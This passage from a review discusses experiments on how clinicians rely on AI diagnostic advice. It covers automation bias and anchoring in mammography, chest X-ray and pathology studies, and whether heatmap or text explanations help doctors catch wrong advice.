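The radiologist saw the advice before making a decision in half of the altered readings, and after making an initial decision in the other half.

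| Readings in which the radiologist followed altered advice | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice after an initial decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane and colleagues call the behaviour in the top row automation bias and the behaviour in the bottom row anchoring. The top row may overstate the AI's influence, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories and some would have chosen the wrong one on their own. The bottom row avoids this problem because the radiologists had first chosen the right category and then gave it up. The researchers recommend an independent first reading, but the bottom row shows that it gives only limited protection. Without heatmaps, the radiologists abandoned a correct first impression in about a third of the altered cases.

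There is some evidence that the radiologists still accepted correct advice. On the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% with no help. But this comparison combines the effects of the AI's advice and the heatmap, so it doesn't show whether the heatmap made radiologists reject some correct categories.

#### The order of the sessions

The study was fully crossed, so every radiologist read every case in every condition, but the order was fixed and the heatmap session always came last. By that third session, the radiologists had read each mammogram twice and had used this AI on 200 cases, 60 of them with altered advice. They may have noticed that it was often wrong and trusted it less, with or without a heatmap. A group that used the AI twice without heatmaps would show how much of the fall came from experience with the AI.

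The effect is large enough that order may not explain all of it. But the heatmap's own contribution could be considerably smaller than half.

#### What the heatmaps showed when the advice was wrong

Grad-CAM explains a network's output, but here the researchers had produced the wrong categories themselves. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the categories but none to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still came from the network's original output, they would have explained the right answer but appeared next to a wrong one.

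Suppose the network rated a mass as category 4 and the researchers changed this to 3. The heatmap would still highlight the mass based on the original score, and a radiologist might wonder why the AI had highlighted something it rated probably benign. If the network itself had underrated the mass, there would be no such clue, because the category and the heatmap would come from the same mistaken analysis. The clue may have been weak even in this experiment, since Grad-CAM can produce a clear patch for something the network rates as very unlikely. But the heatmaps could still have worked better here than they would against an AI's real mistakes.

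#### Experience

The two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of readings when it came first, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. With heatmaps, the rates fell to 20.0% and about one in six, respectively. Each pair had 60 such readings, so the initial gap was seven readings. With two people in each group, that gap could reflect individual habits as easily as experience, and the researchers advise caution about these comparisons.

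Roughly one in five altered cases still misled the radiologists when they had heatmaps. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have misread the heatmap, given too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or used mental shortcuts when pressed for time. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations, but the published accounts of the study don't mention its use. A radiologist who misread the heatmap would probably have looked at the highlighted tissue, while one who relied on a shortcut might hardly have looked at it. When radiologists resisted the advice, gaze data could also show whether the heatmap had prompted them to look again, as the guidance account predicts, or whether they had simply become more sceptical of the AI.

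### A biased model and patients with breathing failure

In an earlier and much larger experiment, heatmaps gave no clear protection. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray.

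Two descriptions came without AI and provided a baseline. Six came with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a built-in bias. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray, and those for the biased models highlighted areas with little relevance to the diagnosis.

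| Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but this improvement could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but it is unlikely that heatmaps could have recovered most of the loss.

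The researchers randomly assigned participants to see heatmaps or not, so practice can't explain the result of comparing the two groups. This makes that result more reliable than the one from the six breast radiologists.

### Why heatmaps might expose one error and not another

A heatmap can reveal an error only if the clinician recognises that something is wrong with it. Jabbour and colleagues gave participants heatmaps that should have looked suspicious, but a patch in an odd place doesn't show why the model used that area. In the doctor-and-nurse experiment described earlier, researchers could find a gender bias from heatmaps because they knew what kind of problem to look for. A clinician who sees a biased model's heatmap for one elderly patient has no such pattern to look for, and participants saw only three predictions from biased models. They might easily have taken an irrelevant patch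 for a software quirk.

The tasks also differed. In the mammography experiment, all the evidence was in the image. The hospital clinicians also had the patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, but the heatmap covered only the X-ray. A participant could think the X-ray explanation was poor and still accept a diagnosis of pneumonia because the patient had a fever.

Expertise is another possible reason, because a breast radiologist knows better than a general hospital doctor which tissue should matter. But expertise alone can't be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions. The researchers had prepared the suggestions but told the radiologists that a new AI had made them. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms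 when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so for 79.7% and 19.8%. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) covers the same study, whose interface also displayed a heatmap.

This experiment used the same kind of task and expertise as the study by Pesapane and colleagues. The AI's first ten suggestions were always right, to establish that the system was credible, and after that it made errors at the same 30% rate as in Pesapane's study. The six radiologists in Pesapane's study could have learned that their AI was not credible before they saw any heatmaps. This difference suggests that what clinicians learn about an AI beforehand may matter more than the heatmap, although the two experiments also measured reliance differently. Dratsch's team plans to use eye tracking to study how radiologists reach decisions with AI.

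In a third mammography experiment, summarised in Veterinary View Box's *How do AI recommendations affect radiologist interpretation*, Mohammad Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists different amounts of explanatory information or different messages about AI. The radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions whichever version they received. The halving in the newer study is therefore unusual even among experiments with radiologists and mammograms, which is a reason to repeat that study with the order of sessions randomised.

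### When a good explanation supports bad advice

An AI's explanation can be accurate even when its advice is wrong. For example, it might correctly highlight a hazy patch in the lower left lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how such combinations affect people reading chest X-rays.

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions and told participants that each condition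 used a different AI, so that distrust of one would not carry over to the next.

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the median and named the four combinations:

| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Convincing: supports the right answer | Confusing: casts doubt on the right answer |
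| **AI is wrong** | Misleading: supports the error | Revealing: helps to expose the error |

Explanations helped in the convincing and revealing cases, where their quality matched the correctness of the advice. They tended to do harm in the two mismatched cases, where accuracy with heatmaps alone was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation.

#### Why the match matters

Participants seem to have treated the quality of the explanation as evidence about the advice. This works only if good explanations are more common when the AI is right. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *g* the share of right cases with a good explanation, and *b* the share of wrong cases with a good explanation. The chance that the AI is right, given a good explanation, is

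$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{r\,g}{r\,g + (1-r)\,b}$$

Suppose the AI is right in 70% of cases, and its explanation is good in 80% of the cases it gets right and 30% of the cases it gets wrong. The AI is then right in 86% of cases with a good explanation, or 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.09), and in 40% of cases with a poor one. A clinician who accepted advice with good explanations and rejected the rest would be right in 77% of cases, compared with 70% for a clinician who accepted all of it.

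Now suppose that 60% of explanations are good whether the AI is right or wrong. The chance that the AI is right is still 70% when its explanation is good, so the explanation doesn't help the clinician judge the advice. A clinician who still used the same rule would be right only 54% of the time, because they would reject much of the good advice and accept most of the bad. Making explanations more accurate in general is therefore not enough, and an AI that explains its mistakes very well could be more dangerous than one that explains them poorly.

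This could also explain the conflicting results above. If the altered mammography advice came with unaltered heatmaps, some heatmaps may not have matched the category, which would have revealed the error. The biased models also gave poor explanations for poor advice, so heatmaps should have helped the hospital clinicians too if they noticed the problem, but the benefit may have been too small to detect. An improvement of four or five points, similar to the effects in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, would fit within the confidence interval that Jabbour and colleagues report.

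#### Text persuaded more than heatmaps

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the written explanation was relatively correct, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had no explanation.

Yet the participants liked the text best. On average, they ranked heatmaps last, below no explanation, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. As in the dermatology experiments, clinicians' opinions of an explanation poorly predicted whether it helped them.

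Some of the heatmap's advantage may have come from this lower trust. A clinician who trusts the AI less will reject more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Consistent with this, when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with heatmaps. Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

When explanation and advice matched, accuracy was highest with text and heatmap combined, 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 points above heatmaps alone. The paper gives the combination's gain over no explanation as 4.3% in one passage and 6.3% in another. Even the larger figure implies that heatmaps alone improved accuracy by only about two points over no explanation in these cases.

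The text and the heatmap may complement each other. The text could describe a finding's size, severity and location, while the heatmap came from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells and could show little more than the general area. Participants with both could check whether the two referred to the same part of the lung. That would catch some errors without a close look at the X-ray, but would miss errors on which the two agreed.

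Decision times don't show whether participants did this. Decisions took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The times didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect explanations. But similar times don't mean that people inspected the X-ray equally well, as the chocolate-bar experiment showed. Eye tracking could show whether people compared the text with the heatmap, with the X-ray, or with neither. Han and colleagues' gaze study suggests that written guidance can send people back to the X-ray.

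#### Highlighted areas and example images

A heatmap is a local explanation, which refers to the image in front of the clinician. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general, for example by showing a typical X-ray of the disease for comparison. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2024) compared the two by showing chest X-rays with simulated AI advice to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists.

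When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct in only 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Highlighting the relevant area helped physicians accept good advice, but neither kind of explanation did much to protect them from bad advice. Physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they had local explanations, whether or not the advice was right. They may have agreed faster because the highlighted area led them straight to the evidence or because they inspected the X-ray less. Recording their gaze on the highlighted area and the rest of the X-ray would help to tell which.

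### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies in which people used heatmaps or similar displays. The review covers only real networks and real explanations, and it assesses performance, not whether people liked the explanations. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 55% had at least one comparison in which explanations improved performance, 30% had one in which they worsened it, and 70% had one in which they had no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could report more than one of these results.

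How much the heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They were most useful in tasks about the AI, such as working out whether a network relied on a forbidden feature, and there they helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a scan showed disease, they helped mainly when the AI was right. Clinicians usually have to judge the image, so heatmaps may help them least when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help.

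Müller suggests that this is because heatmaps serve a different function in each case. A developer looking for faults wants to know which parts of the image the network used. A clinician wants to know what the tissue is, but a heatmap shows only where something is. The exception that best supports this explanation is a study in which one type of heatmap helped chess players choose a move. The players already knew how to evaluate the pieces but needed to know which ones to consider.

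Heatmaps usually did not improve medical experts' classifications. In one study, they helped experts when the AI was right but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images. In several other studies, people agreed with the AI more often when they saw heatmaps but did not become more accurate. The type of heatmap made little difference.

Only six of the 68 studies used medical images, at least 62% recruited laypeople, and only about half reported statistical tests. The review is therefore better evidence that heatmaps have no dependable benefit than a basis for estimating their effect in hospitals. Müller also searched the literature in February 2024, before the newer mammography experiment. That experiment goes against the main pattern, because radiologists had a task about the image and heatmaps appeared to help when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that the altered categories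 turned part of the work into a task about the AI, in which radiologists could find errors by noticing that the category and heatmap didn't match.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Time pressure could make clinicians rely more on an AI, since checking its output takes time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested this without heatmaps in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Their 28 participants, a mix of pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour.

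Participants estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant switched from the correct side to the wrong one in agreement with the AI, and in 29, from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but at the threshold that affects the patient's care, these switches introduced more errors than they corrected.

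The researchers report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 36% for radiologists without heatmaps, because the denominators differ. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, participants would have received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 harmful switches would be 27% of those.

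Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 23% one day might say 27% two weeks later, and if the AI was wrong in the same direction, this would count as automation bias. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the four radiologists classified the same 200 images twice without AI, six weeks apart. This is a useful safeguard because it shows how often readers change their minds unprompted.

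#### Did time pressure increase reliance?

To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far a participant moved from the initial estimate *I* with how far the final estimate *F* remained from the AI's estimate *A*:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A| + |F-I|}$$

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. But the formula doesn't account for the direction of the change, so ordinary inconsistency between a pathologist's two estimates also counts as reliance. A pathologist who moved from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would score 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, although the influence formula from the drug-dose study would give −0.5.

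The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. This difference was statistically significant, but pathologists may be less consistent when hurried, which could raise the score by itself. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition. The estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points versus 19.4), but with so few cases this could easily be due to chance.

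Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data with a model that treats the final answer as a weighted average of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the participant's own. It had more weight when participants were under time pressure. The researchers describe this as anchoring, but they cite work suggesting that giving independent advice about half the weight is usually rational, and here the advice improved accuracy on average. Heavy reliance is a bias only if it exceeds what the quality of the advice justifies, or if people rely as much on bad advice as on good.

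Participants who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. This last relationship could be causal in either direction, since people may become confident because the AI agrees with them.

Eye tracking would be especially useful here because the tissue and the AI's number were in different parts of the screen. With the countdown running, pathologists might read the number first and only glance at the tissue, which would be substitution. Or they might inspect the tissue as usual and then choose a number between their own estimate and the AI's. Both could produce the same final estimate.

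### Following the AI after reading the image correctly

Newer experiments suggest that some reliance has little to do with how clinicians read the image. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases with different levels of explanation and AI confidence. High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made participants slower and less likely to agree with the AI. A confidence score can therefore change how carefully people work even though it doesn't highlight any part of the image.

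Researchers can also ask clinicians why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents said either that the AI had shown them a finding they had overlooked or that they trusted the AI more than themselves. The first reason corresponds closely to guidance and the second to substitution. But residents who give the first reason may have fixated on the finding earlier and dismissed it. Researchers could test such reports by recording gaze before the AI's advice appears.

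Gaze data would be less helpful for understanding the errors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in which residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for each patient. Some cases came with a wrong risk estimate from a language model. When residents chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. An eye tracker might have recorded these residents inspecting the lesion thoroughly, since they had interpreted the mammogram correctly before choosing the wrong plan. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.
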